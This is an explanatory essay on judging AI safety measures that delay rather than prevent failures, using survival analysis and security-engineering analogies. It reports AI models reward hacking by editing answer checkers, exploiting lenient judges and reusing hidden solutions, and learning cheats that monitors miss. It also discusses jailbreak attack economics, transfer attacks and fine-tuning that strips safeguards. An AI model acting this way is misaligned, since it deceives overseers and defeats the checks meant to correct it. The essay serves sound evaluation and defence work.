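# Judging safety measures that postpone failure instead of preventing it

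## What it means to postpone a failure

A safety measure postpones a failure if the failure still happens, but only after more training, more attempted attacks, more hours of skilled work or more money spent. Prevention means that the failure never happens, however long the pressure lasts. Many of the measures that developers use to keep AI language models safe may only postpone failures, and evaluators cannot distinguish postponement from prevention if they stop testing early.

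Doctors face the same problem with cancer treatment. *Is there a subgroup of long-term evolution among patients*, a study of lung cancer registries, examines whether progress in treatment consists of "real cures, or just delays" in the passage to advanced disease. It uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until something happens. The same tools work for AI models, with time measured in training steps or attack attempts instead of months.

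### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets. In pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at each point. After each batch of predictions, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. A base model given a question may continue with more questions, as if it were writing a quiz.

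Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, this dataset pairs instructions with good responses, and the model is still trained to predict the next token.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The process then repeats with new answers. The reward can come from people's judgments. Annotators compare answers, a separate network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and that network then scores far more answers than people could. The reward can also come from a mechanical check, such as a program that runs the model's code against a set of tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment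 by more than 100 independent experts, describes this as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and notes its use for mathematics and code.

Developers use the same techniques to teach refusal. They show the model examples in which it declines to help with, say, building a bomb, and they reward answers that decline over answers that comply. They cannot push this too far, because an over-cautious model also turns away legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. The more important limitation here is that a model trained to refuse may still hold dangerous knowledge in its weights. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for testing how safeguards hold up when someone modifies a model, distinguishes safeguards based on refusal from those based on ignorance, where the model lacks the dangerous knowledge. Refusal is a strong tendency that other pressures can outweigh.

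### Three failures that can come late

The reward in reinforcement learning stands in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. For example, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests stand in for working code (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*). Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the stand-in instead of doing the task. In an early example, a program steering a boat in a racing game learned to score by circling to collect power-ups, without finishing the race.

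*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a small setting to make the definition of reward hacking exact. The model gets some numbers and a target, and must combine the numbers arithmetically to reach the target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, the honest answer is 3 × 7 + 5. But the model can also edit the program that checks the answer, so that any answer passes. Passing the check earns the proxy reward, which training uses. A separate calculation, hidden from the model during training, gives the true reward. Reward hacking is any run with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

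A model can do honest work for a long stretch of training before cheating becomes common. The onset of reward hacking is the first training step at which it passes a stated rate, and *SimHack* (2026) treats onset as something a developer might forecast before starting the run. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a case of late cheating in a coding model. The developers blocked the known ways of looking up a published solution, but new ones emerged in later stages of reinforcement learning, so they built a stronger block. They could not have detected the problem from the score alone, because training can reinforce reward hacking so that, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes it, scores rise while the model gets no better at the task.

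A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to start a stranger's car, be refused, and reword the request until the thirtieth wording works. After the developer's next update, the same person might need three hundred wordings. A universal jailbreak is worth much more effort because it works across most requests in a domain. The update may well have consisted of adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which the model fails and training it on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result a game of cat and mouse, since developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and the training set can't include attacks that nobody has found yet.

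The remaining failure is the loss of a model's safeguards through further training. It can happen to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download and train them. Suppose a small firm fine-tunes one on its customer emails to get the tone right, then notices that the model answers requests it used to refuse. Hossain and colleagues call this accidental tampering. Fine-tuning a model in order to remove its safeguards is a fine-tuning attack. Tamper resistance is the amount of further training that a safeguard withstands before it is lost, so refusals that survive 5,000 steps of fine-tuning are more tamper-resistant than refusals that survive 50.

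### Why pressure tends to end in failure

In all these cases, the pressure on the safety measure continues. A reinforcement learning run samples huge numbers of answers, an attacker keeps rewording a request, or someone with the model's weights keeps training it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from an organisation that evaluates new AI models, explains that training drifts towards cheating because reinforcement learning finds and reinforces whatever earns high reward, and cheating is an effective way to earn it.

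A safety measure that only hides a flaw delays the failure without preventing it. Suppose one sampled answer in 10,000 happens to contain a certain trick. The chance that the trick has not yet appeared is 37% after 10,000 samples and below 1% after 50,000. If a safety measure makes the trick ten times rarer, the chance falls to the same levels after 100,000 and 500,000 samples.

In reinforcement learning, once a model happens to find a way to cheat that scores well, it becomes more likely to cheat again. The algorithm makes similar answers more probable, so cheating can go from rare to common in a short stretch of training. Fine-tuning attacks depend less on luck. Each step shifts the weights a little further towards compliance, so success depends on how many steps it takes before the model stops refusing.

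A postponed failure tends to happen eventually, but not always. The developer may remove the flaw. The pressure may stop because the provider bans the attacker or the training run ends, which statisticians call a competing event. Or the chance of failure may shrink over time. If the chance of finding the trick starts at one in 10,000 and shrinks by one part in 10,000 with every sample, perhaps because the model comes to produce honest solutions almost every time, then about 37% of runs never find it, however long they continue. Nobody should count on this without evidence, but a flaw can remain in the reward and do no damage in a good share of runs, so its presence does not prove that failure is coming.

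### Telling delay from prevention

A measure delays a failure if the failure comes later but the same share of trials eventually fail. A measure prevents the failure in trials that would have failed without it and now never will. The same measure can delay some failures and prevent others.

Suppose an attacker works on each of a set of harmful requests until the model gives a usable answer. Each request is one trial, and the usable answer is the failure event. The clock counts attempts and stops at the failure event. The survival curve plots the share of trials that have not yet failed against the number of attempts. It starts at 100% and can only stay level or fall.

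Suppose that without any new measure, the share of requests for which the safeguards still hold halves with every 100 attempts. Call this share S₀(t), where t is the number of attempts. A measure that only delays failure might stretch the curve by a factor of four, giving S₀(t/4). Each level of damage then takes four times as many attempts to reach, but the curve still falls to zero. A measure that prevents failure might instead remove the flaw for 47% of the requests and do nothing for the others. Its curve is 0.47 + 0.53 × S₀(t), which drops quickly at first and then levels off at 47%. In *No cure for cure models*, Putter and Andersen (2026) give the same formula for medicine, where the constant is the share of patients who are cured.

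With these invented figures, the share of requests on which the model still holds out runs as follows.

| Attempts per request | No measure | Delay: curve stretched fourfold | Prevention: 47% of requests never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 84% | 73% |
| 200 | 25% | 71% | 60% |
| 400 | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 25% | 47% |
| 1,600 | about 0% | 6% | 47% |
| 3,200 | about 0% | 0.4% | 47% |

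A pass/fail test fixes one budget of attempts and counts how many trials have failed by then. With 400 attempts, both measures get 50%, so the test cannot distinguish them. With 100 or 200 attempts, the result is misleading because the delaying measure scores better, and a developer relying on it would choose the measure that eventually fails on every request. With five attempts, everything looks safe, since even the unprotected model has not yet failed on about 97% of requests.

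Testing at several budgets shows the shape of the curve but doesn't settle what happens beyond the largest budget. When a trial ends before any failure (a censored trial), the tester knows only that its time to failure is longer than the test. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, point out that such a trial looks exactly like one that would never fail, so the observation has to be long enough before a level stretch in the curve is good evidence that some trials would never fail. Putter and Andersen are more doubtful, arguing that a curve can stay level for a while and then drop again.

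Whether a measure prevents a failure or postpones it also depends on how broadly the failure is defined. Suppose a developer catches a model cheating on a coding test and penalises it each time a monitor detects the cheating. METR warns that this discourages cheating somewhat but also favours cheating that the monitor misses. The number of detected cheats falls, but the developer cannot tell from that number alone whether the cheating has stopped, been postponed, or become harder to detect. METR considers fixing the exploit in the scoring program a more robust remedy, though a harder one. Even then, Rogero observes that AI agents often look for another way to cheat when one is closed, so a sound fix can prevent one exploit while only delaying cheating in general.

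Delaying a failure can still be useful, but only if the exposure ends, or somebody acts, before the failure occurs. Suppose reward hacking would have set in at training step 600, and a measure moves its onset to step 1,400. If the developer ends training at step 1,000, the delay is as good as prevention for that run, but it would not be for a run that continued to step 2,000. A jailbreak that takes ten times as many attempts gives a provider more chances to notice the attacker and close the account, though a program that makes the attempts automatically might get through them in an afternoon. Delay is even harder to use with open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights, and the developer cannot ban the person who holds a copy or force a repair on it.

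## How long a delay has to last

How long a delay has to last depends on how quickly a competing event ends the exposure, so a developer can work out the required length before running any test. That order is better because someone who has already measured a delay will be tempted to call it sufficient.

In physical security, a barrier has to delay an intruder until guards can arrive. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of slides from the US nuclear laboratory Sandia, draws one timeline for the intruder, who crosses the site, gets through the barriers and takes the material, and another for the response, in which an alarm goes off, somebody checks it and guards set out. The guards must need less time than the intruder still needs after the first detection, so a wall that adds ten minutes is not enough if the intruder has nothing else left to do and the guards take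 twelve. The International Atomic Energy Agency accepts in its guidance that intruders can eventually defeat any barrier, and points out that only delay after the first detection helps the response.

### A race between success and a ban

Suppose a provider runs a model on its own servers and watches for abuse. Each jailbreak attempt has a chance p of working and, independently, a chance q of getting the account banned. The attacker keeps trying until one of these happens. Let P be the chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban.

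The first attempt works with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q) it neither works nor leads to a ban, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance P as before. So P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P, which rearranges to

P = p / (p + q − pq).

In this example, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding (p = 0.001) and a 2% chance of getting the attacker banned (q = 0.02). Without bans, an attacker would need 1,000 attempts on average to succeed. With them, the ban comes after about 50 attempts on average, so the chance of succeeding before a ban (P) is only 4.8%. A safety measure that halves p doubles the average number of attempts needed without bans to 2,000 and lowers P to 2.4%. The measure only delays failure, yet it stops about half of the attackers who would have succeeded before a ban. If q is zero, P is 100% with or without the measure, and the attacker just needs more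 attempts.

Doubling q to 0.04 without changing p also brings P down to 2.4%. When both chances are small, P depends almost entirely on the ratio between them, so catching attackers twice as fast lowers P by about as much as making the model twice as hard to break.

This arithmetic gives the attacker one account. Someone who opens a new account after each ban gets to run the race again.

| Accounts | p = 0.001, q = 0.02 | p halved to 0.0005 |
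|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 20 | 62% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 92% |
| Any number, no bans (q = 0) | 100% | 100% |

A hundred accounts is not many for an attacker. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three rival laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 per account. Even if every account ended in a ban, the ban chance was only about 0.15% per exchange, and at that rate an attacker with p = 0.001 would succeed on 40% of accounts. Bans for jailbreaking may come sooner, because requests meant to copy a model's abilities probably look more like ordinary use than jailbreaks do. But jailbreakers can draw on the same supply of accounts. When an account is banned, "a new one takes its place", according to Anthropic (quoted in The Hacker News,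 2026). One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Against 20,000 accounts, with q still at 2%, p would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 1.4 million to hold the attacker's chance of success at 50%.

A ban counts as a competing event only to the extent that it is hard for the banned user to return. Identity checks make returning harder. *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (Tech Times UK, 2026) describes such checks and reports complaints from Russian passport holders who lost their accounts afterwards, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to measure this difficulty. One group of testers attacks the model without actually being banned. A separate group measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks, and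 the developer adds that time to the first group's recorded time for each ban it would have received. This method treats a ban as a further delay, which is what it is for a determined attacker.

### Fixed work and lotteries

The formula gives every attempt the same chance of success, however many came before it. Some attacks, though, can't succeed until the attacker has done a certain amount of work. A safety measure can have the same average time to failure against both kinds of attack and still give very different protection.

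Suppose breaking a model takes 7 hours on average. If success comes by luck at a constant rate, 100 people working at once can expect their first success after a hundredth of that time, about 4 minutes. If each person must instead do 7 hours of work that can't be shared, the first success comes after 7 hours however many people try. A lone attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding within the first hour if success depends on luck, and no chance if it requires the full 7 hours of work.

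Suppose a provider needs 24 hours to notice an attacker and shut them out for good, and will accept a 5% chance that the attack succeeds first. If the attack takes a fixed amount of work, a delay of just over 24 hours is enough. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the average delay has to be nearly 20 times as long, about 470 hours, because many attacks succeed early. With 100 independent attackers and the same 5% limit for all of them together, the average delay for each attacker has to be about 47,000 hours, or more than five years of work around the clock.

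When people can divide the work, the delay depends on how many of them there are. Ten people who each search a tenth of the possibilities finish in a tenth of the time one person would need. Jailbreaking is probably a mixture of spending some hours learning how a model's defences behave and then making a run of guesses. The time one expert took to jailbreak one model doesn't show how much of the work was learning, divisible search or guessing, so a developer who has only that figure should assume that success depends on a lucky guess.

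### What ends the exposure

In a training run, a safety measure has to delay failure until training ends. The developer usually knows the planned number of steps in advance, so the required delay is a single number, and stopping early reduces it. But if the next run starts from the same weights with the same flaw in the reward, the delay has to last through that run too.

For a model on the provider's servers, a ban, a patch or, in the extreme case, the withdrawal of access can end the exposure. If finding a jailbreak is a lottery, with the same odds on every attempt, a patch sets the attacker back only if it lowers those odds, because an attacker who has found nothing after 23 hours has no progress to lose. If finding one takes a fixed amount of work, the attacker may lose all their progress when the model changes, provided the work was specific to the old version. In both cases, a patch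 closes a jailbreak after someone has found it, which limits how long the attacker can use it.

Whether such a limit is good enough depends on how long the harm takes. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer worried about novices, each with less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks of help from the model to cause large-scale harm. In their simulation, the novices start at random times, and then a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Risk begins to rise at once, but it takes three months to pass the developer's risk limit because most of the novices still have a lot of work to do. A developer who reacts within one month has time to spare. The three months come from example settings in what they call a toy model, and the one month is arbitrary, so neither figure should reassure a real developer, but the comparison between them carries over. In this case, the safeguards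 could fail immediately and the large-scale harm would still not happen, provided that somebody noticed the jailbreak.

In their model, attackers can also give up before they succeed, without the provider doing anything to stop them. The model treats safeguards as adding time to a project and gives each novice a limit on the time they will spend. If a project takes ten weeks with an unguarded model and safeguards add five, they prevent attacks by novices who would have spent ten weeks but not fifteen, even if no one is banned.

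Once a model's weights are released, the only one of these events that can still happen is the attacker giving up. If even one person persists and publishes a copy with the safeguards removed, the delay for everyone else shrinks to the time it takes to download that copy.

### What makes a delay shorter than its measurement

Safeguards on a hosted model delay later attackers less once someone shares a way around them. Clymer and colleagues note that people who find and publish a jailbreak need not intend any misuse. The time saved can be large. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts jailbroke one model in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but took over seven hours on a better-defended model with no publicly known weakness. A time to failure measured with testers who start from nothing therefore describes only the first attacker, because later ones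 can start from what the first posted.

An attacker can also do the slow part of an attack on a different model. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much computing different attacks need. In one experiment, an attack was developed on a small open model with half a billion weights and then tried on a different model with 8 billion. It worked on 15% of the harmful requests. More computing never brought it close to half of them, so the larger model did resist. But the attacker would do the development on their own copy of the small model, where the larger model's provider couldn't monitor it. In the IAEA's terms, all of that delay comes before detection, and the ban chance q applies only to the few final attempts on the larger model.

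Attack tools improve for everyone at once, even if the model doesn't change. Delays that depend on the cost of computing also shrink as computing gets cheaper. If the price of an attack halves every year, an attack that costs $1 million today will cost less than $1,000 in ten years. An estimate of a delay in hours or dollars should therefore include the date it was made, and a requirement meant to hold for several years needs a margin for the decline.

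### Why security engineers value delay

Most of the security that people rely on is delay. Cryptographers describe the strength of a system by its work factor, the effort an adversary needs to break it. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. The search can be divided evenly among machines, but a million of them would still need around five million years. The secret will stop mattering long before then, which is enough for the competing-event argument to hold. A shortcut that avoids trying the keys one by one could make the delay much shorter, and cryptographers put much of their effort into looking for one.

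Safes are closer to the present state of AI safeguards, because their makers promise only minutes of resistance. UL's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also called UL 687, has classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-60X6. TL means an attack with tools, TRTL means torches and tools, the number is the length of the test in minutes, and X6 means that all six sides are tested. Safe & Vault Store, a retailer, says the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe. The testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and may take a safe apart beforehand. A TL-30 label means only that they failed to open the door, or cut a hole six inches square through it, in 30 minutes.

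Rules for using safes can specify what a safe's delay has to outlast, such as the time until the next inspection or the response to an alarm. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 2001.43 Storage*, requires agencies that keep Top Secret papers in an approved safe to also either have someone inspect it every two hours, fit an alarm that brings people within 15 minutes, or protect the surrounding area in layers and fit a better lock. For papers classified as Secret, one level down, the approved safe is enough.

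According to GSA's *AA-F-358J*, a US government specification for security cabinets, a Class 6 cabinet resists surreptitious entry, which is meant to leave no trace, for 20 man-hours. An inspection every two hours is easily frequent enough for that. But the same cabinet resists covert entry, which leaves traces only a specialist would find, for 30 man-minutes, so an intruder could finish well before the next inspection. Class 5 containers add ten minutes against forced entry, according to NAVFAC, a US Navy engineering command. Guards who take the full 15 minutes would arrive too late unless the alarm sounds before the intruder reaches the safe. So a delay and a response can each meet its own standard, and the response can still come too late. A developer who quotes hours of resistance to jailbreaks, and separately a time for closing accounts, should check that accounts can be closed within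 those hours.

Ehghaghi and colleagues want to apply the work factor to language models, because a pass/fail test at a fixed budget doesn't measure how much effort each success took. They argue that a defender should aim to raise the minimum effort an attack takes until realistic attackers lose interest, and doesn't need perfect robustness. This approach relies on the attacker giving up, which is reasonable where the attacker is after money and has other targets.

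Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three sizes of one open model family, from half a billion to 7 billion weights. For the attack that required the most computing, the amount needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold with size. For the attack that required the least, which an attacker will naturally choose, it rose only 2.8-fold. Running that attack on 200 requests, with up to ten attempts at each, took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics card. That is 9 to 18 seconds per request, which is too short a delay to make an attacker give up. The models were of modest size, so we can't infer much from the results about the best-defended commercial models, but the delay there also depends on the attack that requires the least computing.

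### The adaptation buffer

Another argument for delay does not depend on stopping the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute concedes that developers are unlikely to safeguard every model that reaches a dangerous level of ability, since reaching that level gets cheaper every year. It argues that strong defences on the leading models are still useful because they put off the day when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. It calls the time gained an "adaptation buffer" and notes that others already use the phrase.

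The notes to a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*) confirm that the phrase comes from Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* responds to people who want to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands indefinitely. She thinks this would fail, and would become more intrusive as it failed, because a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. The realistic alternative is to treat the gap between the leading models and the widely available ones as a limited time in which to prepare. Developers can lengthen that time by holding back the spread of a dangerous ability for a while, and forecasters can lengthen it by seeing the ability coming sooner, so that preparation starts earlier. The underlying idea is somewhat older. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced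 AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had argued that controlling who develops and gets AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that society should also reduce the harm AI does at any given level of spread.

A delay is long enough if society finishes preparing before it ends. Preparation here means repairing the power grid or stockpiling protective equipment, so that the same attack does less damage. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this preparation in its definition of acceptable risk, so a model release that is acceptable in a well-prepared society can be unacceptable in a less prepared one.

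The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard on a closed model cannot delay attackers for longer than that gap, because they will switch once an open model has the same ability and no working safeguards. If such a model appears after eight months, defences that would have held for ten years delay attackers by only eight months. Toner's examples of preparation, which include a universal flu vaccine and new security practices across critical infrastructure, would take many years. Forecasting helps because work can begin before the ability exists, but someone still has to begin it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested". Toner also accepts that if AI advances very fast, with several new threats at once, the time to prepare may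 be too short to avoid a catastrophe. The chance to prepare is a good reason to want delay, but until someone can name the preparation and the date it will be ready, it is a weak reason to count any particular delay as safety.

### Where delay is not enough

The value of a delay depends on how much harm a single failure does. A fraudster who makes 1,000 attempts a day to get a model to write convincing scam letters, with a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt, succeeds about once a day. Halving p reduces that to once every two days, or about 180 fewer letters over a year, even if nobody ever bans the fraudster. For small, repeated harms, a slower rate is a benefit in itself, and the competing-event argument is too strict because it is only about the first failure.

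For a catastrophe, the first failure is what matters. Suppose a measure doubles the average wait for one from 50 years to 100, at a constant rate. The chance that it happens within the first ten years falls from 18% to 9.5%. That is a large improvement, but most people would still find the risk far too high, even though "a hundred years on average" sounds safe. The requirement for such failures therefore has to be a maximum chance of failure before a stated event, rather than an average delay. The speed of the harm also matters. Clymer and colleagues say that their argument is hard to make when a few requests are enough to do serious harm, or when the harm follows within days, because a developer who takes a month to react would react too late. They leave such cases open.

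A delay is harder to rely on when a model's weights are released, because the developer can't repair the safeguard if it fails early. If a safeguard lasts an hour instead of the expected month, the provider of a hosted model can restrict access that afternoon, while a developer who has published the weights can only warn people. The delay may still discourage people with little time or money, and it may add to the adaptation buffer. But it seems right to ask for a much larger safety margin before release, and to exclude from it any protection that depends on a later repair.

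The last objection is that delays lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Some of this risk-taking comes from poor measurement. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who attacked 12 defences with methods adapted to each one and succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported that the defences almost never failed. A period without attacks also proves little, and the IAEA warns operators not to conclude that a site's defences have deterred attackers just because nobody has attacked it.

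Even a correct measurement can mislead if the developer responds to it by relaxing other safeguards. In the example with bans, halving p cut the chance of a successful attack from 62% to 39% for someone with 20 accounts. If the developer drops the identity checks because of this improvement and the attacker can now open 40 accounts, the chance rises to 63%. The public is then no safer than before, even though the model is twice as hard to break. The requirement therefore has to state the number of accounts, the ban rate and the response time it assumes, and a developer who changes any of them has to recalculate the required delay.

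## Choosing the failure event and the unit of time

Evaluators must decide how much hacking counts as a failure before they can test a requirement such as "no reward hacking before step 1,000." Failure comes earlier if one cheating answer among thousands is enough than if half of all answers must involve cheating. The unit of time also matters, because a measure that doubles the number of attempts an attack needs may add almost nothing to what the attacker pays.

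### How much failure stops the clock

Researchers place the onset of reward hacking at very different rates. *SimHack* places it at the first step where at least half of sampled answers hack, and *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses a sustained rate of 25%. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) uses a much lower rate. The researchers trained a small model on maths problems with a second language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept a fake answer, like a lone bracket, as correct. Every ten steps, the model answered 100 test problems twice. Onset was the first evaluation where the share of answers using one kind of fake that fooled the judge was at least five percentage points higher than at the start, provided the next evaluation also met this threshold.

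The threshold can decide whether a measure appears to delay anything. Suppose the share of answers that hack follows a logistic curve,

h(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − m)/w)),

where t is the training step, m is the midpoint at which half of the answers hack, and w is the width, which is larger when the rise is more gradual. Without a safety measure, the midpoint is step 80 and the width is 8. With the measure, the midpoint is step 120 and the width is 18.2. The rate reaches a threshold r at step m − w ln((1 − r)/r), which gives these invented figures.

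| Threshold | Onset without the measure | Onset with the measure | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | step 43 | step 36 | −7 steps |
| 2% | step 49 | step 49 | none |
| 5% | step 56 | step 66 | 10 steps |
| 25% | step 71 | step 100 | 29 steps |
| 50% | step 80 | step 120 | 40 steps |

A developer who uses the 50% threshold reports a delay of 40 steps, while one who uses 2% reports no delay. The measure slows the spread of hacking without postponing its start. If each step samples 256 answers, the model has hacked about 87 times by step 49 with the measure, compared with about 42 times without it.

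The choice of threshold matters more in some training runs than in others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model a bonus for a known quirk, such as praising its own answer, so that they could see when it began to exploit the bonus. They then located the onset with 12 different pairs of thresholds. Across these pairs, the onset varied by 14 steps or fewer in four of the six runs, by 46 in another, and by 142 in the last, from step 301 to step 443. The quirk in that last run was a rigid format that the model produced only two times in three even when asked for it, so the hacking grew slowly. Two evaluators who applied different thresholds to that run could disagree about the onset by more steps than many safety measures delay it.

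The right threshold depends on the harm. If the concern is that a training run will stop teaching the model anything useful, 50% is reasonable, since below it most answers are still attempts at the task. If a single hack can do damage, for example because a coding agent alters a system that other people use, the first hack should count as the failure. *SimHack* mentions the worry that hacking learned in training may turn into harmful actions after release. A low threshold suits that worry too, at least while it is unclear how little hacking is enough to cause this.

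When every hack adds to the harm, the total number of hacks is more useful than any threshold. If both runs in the example end at step 100, hacks make up about 21% of all answers without the measure and 5% with it. The measure has prevented about three-quarters of the harm, even though it did not change the 2% onset.

The first occurrence is also a good failure event when one failure leads to more. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes agents that played ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a hidden way to find the solution. The unit of time here is one game. Three models often needed several games to discover the hidden method, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Two other models showed no hacking in this setting.

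It is harder to measure reliably whether the hacking rate has reached a low threshold. If the true rate is 1% and the evaluator samples 200 answers, the sample will contain four or more hacks, and so reach a 2% threshold, about 14% of the time. An evaluator who checks every ten steps will soon get a false alarm. Requiring two evaluations in a row to reach the threshold, as Lyu and colleagues do, cuts the chance of a false alarm to 2% for any given pair.

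### When an automated judge stops the clock

In jailbreak tests, the failure event is usually an automated judge's verdict that an answer is harmful. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, the judge recognises a share r of the successes (its recall), and it wrongly flags a share f of the failed attempts. The clock then stops on any given attempt with probability

pr + (1 − p)f,

and the average recorded time to failure is 1 divided by this.

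When a judge misses successful attacks, failure appears to happen later than it did. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared a purpose-built safety classifier with three general chat models used as judges. The classifier recognised 97% of successful attacks, although about one in six of its flags was wrong. The chat models recognised between 6% and 65%. If misses are independent and there are no false alarms, a recall of 65% makes the average time to failure look 1.5 times as long as it is, and a recall of 6% almost 17 times as long. The ratio of two models' average times to failure stays correct as long as the judge has the same recall for both.

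False alarms distort the ratio too. With p = 0.001, a perfect judge would record an average of 1,000 attempts. A judge that catches every success but also flags 0.5% of failed attempts would record an average of 167. If a safety measure halves p, the true average doubles to 2,000 attempts, but the average recorded by the second judge rises by only 9%, to 182.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for more than 6,000 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. On a balanced subset of these, four other judges did little better than chance. We can't conclude that judges are useless in general, because the selection left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But a test that stops at the first flag depends on how well the judge handles the difficult cases that remain. The problem is worst for attacks that submit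 many random variations of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, because each variation is another chance of a false alarm. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest after it.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. In a test that measures time, the tester can let the attack continue after a flag, have people check the flagged answers in order, and use the time of the first confirmed answer as the failure time. The tester should also have people check a sample of the answers that the judge did not flag, because some of them may be successes that the judge missed.

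### What each clock hides

Time to failure should normally be measured in units of whatever limits the exposure. That means steps if training ends at a planned step, attempts if a provider bans attackers after suspicious requests, hours if a team needs a day to respond, and dollars if an attacker gives up when the money runs out.

**Training steps** are easy to count, but runs differ in how much happens in each one. A run that samples 64 answers per problem gives the model four times as many chances per step to find a trick by chance as a run that samples 16, and more samples can bring the onset forward. Lyu and colleagues point to a unit closer to the cause, the number of fake answers that the judge has already rewarded. In their main runs, onset came after 234 to 804 of these. But a developer can only count them with a separate way of recognising fakes. In fine-tuning attacks, the number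 of examples per step also varies, so a step count is a poor measure of the attacker's effort until someone converts it into examples.

**Tokens** correct for length, which matters when one attempt is a single line and another is a long conversation, but they don't account for the size of the model. Running a model with N weights over L tokens takes about 2NL computing operations, so a token requires 16 times as much computation on a model with 8 billion weights as on one with half a billion.

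**Attempts** are the natural unit of time for a model on a provider's servers. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for using them: every attack on such a model has to query it, providers limit queries and watch them for abuse, and a tester can count them without knowing the model's size. Each separately generated answer counts as one attempt, even if the attacker requests several at once.

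In their tests on one open model, an attack that uses a second model to search for wordings succeeded on 60.5% of requests after five attempts, compared with 43.5% for random variations. After 100 attempts, random variations had the higher success rate, at 96% compared with 91.5%. An attack with eight fixed templates has nothing new to try after eight attempts, so its success rate stays level from then on even if the remaining requests are not safe.

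Counting attempts leaves out the work the attacker does elsewhere. The attack that needed the fewest attempts in these tests, an average of 3.9 per request, made many calls to the attacker's own model before each attempt.

**Expert hours** capture the skill and thought that the other units leave out, but they depend heavily on the expert. Someone who has broken a similar model may need a tenth of the time. As with safes, the tester needs a rule for when the clock runs, such as whether it keeps running while a program works unattended overnight. Expert hours are also expensive to collect, so testers usually run only a few trials.

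Measuring the cost of an attack in dollars can combine wages, tokens and computing in a single figure, which can be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. But a dollar figure doesn't show price changes, and it assumes that the attacker pays the listed price, which isn't true of someone using stolen accounts or a free trial.

A count of **computing operations** does not change with prices or hardware, but it leaves out work that someone has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack with zero operations. It argues that developers will probably patch such jailbreaks in newer models, but that until they do, the attack takes almost no computation. He et al. add that two attacks with the same number of operations can expose the attacker to very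 different risks of detection.

A tester can avoid some of these problems by logging the time, length and cost of every attempt. Anyone who needs a different unit can then convert the results without repeating the test.

### Measuring jailbreaks in computing operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues chose computing operations as their unit because they wanted one scale for attacks that work in very different ways. They tested ten models from three families, none with more than 8 billion weights, using three attacks. A search attack uses the model's own weights to find a string of characters that makes it comply. A rewriting attack has a second model reword the request after each refusal. A template attack puts the request into ready-made wordings. They gave each attack up to ten attempts at each of 200 harmful requests and repeated every test with ten random seeds.

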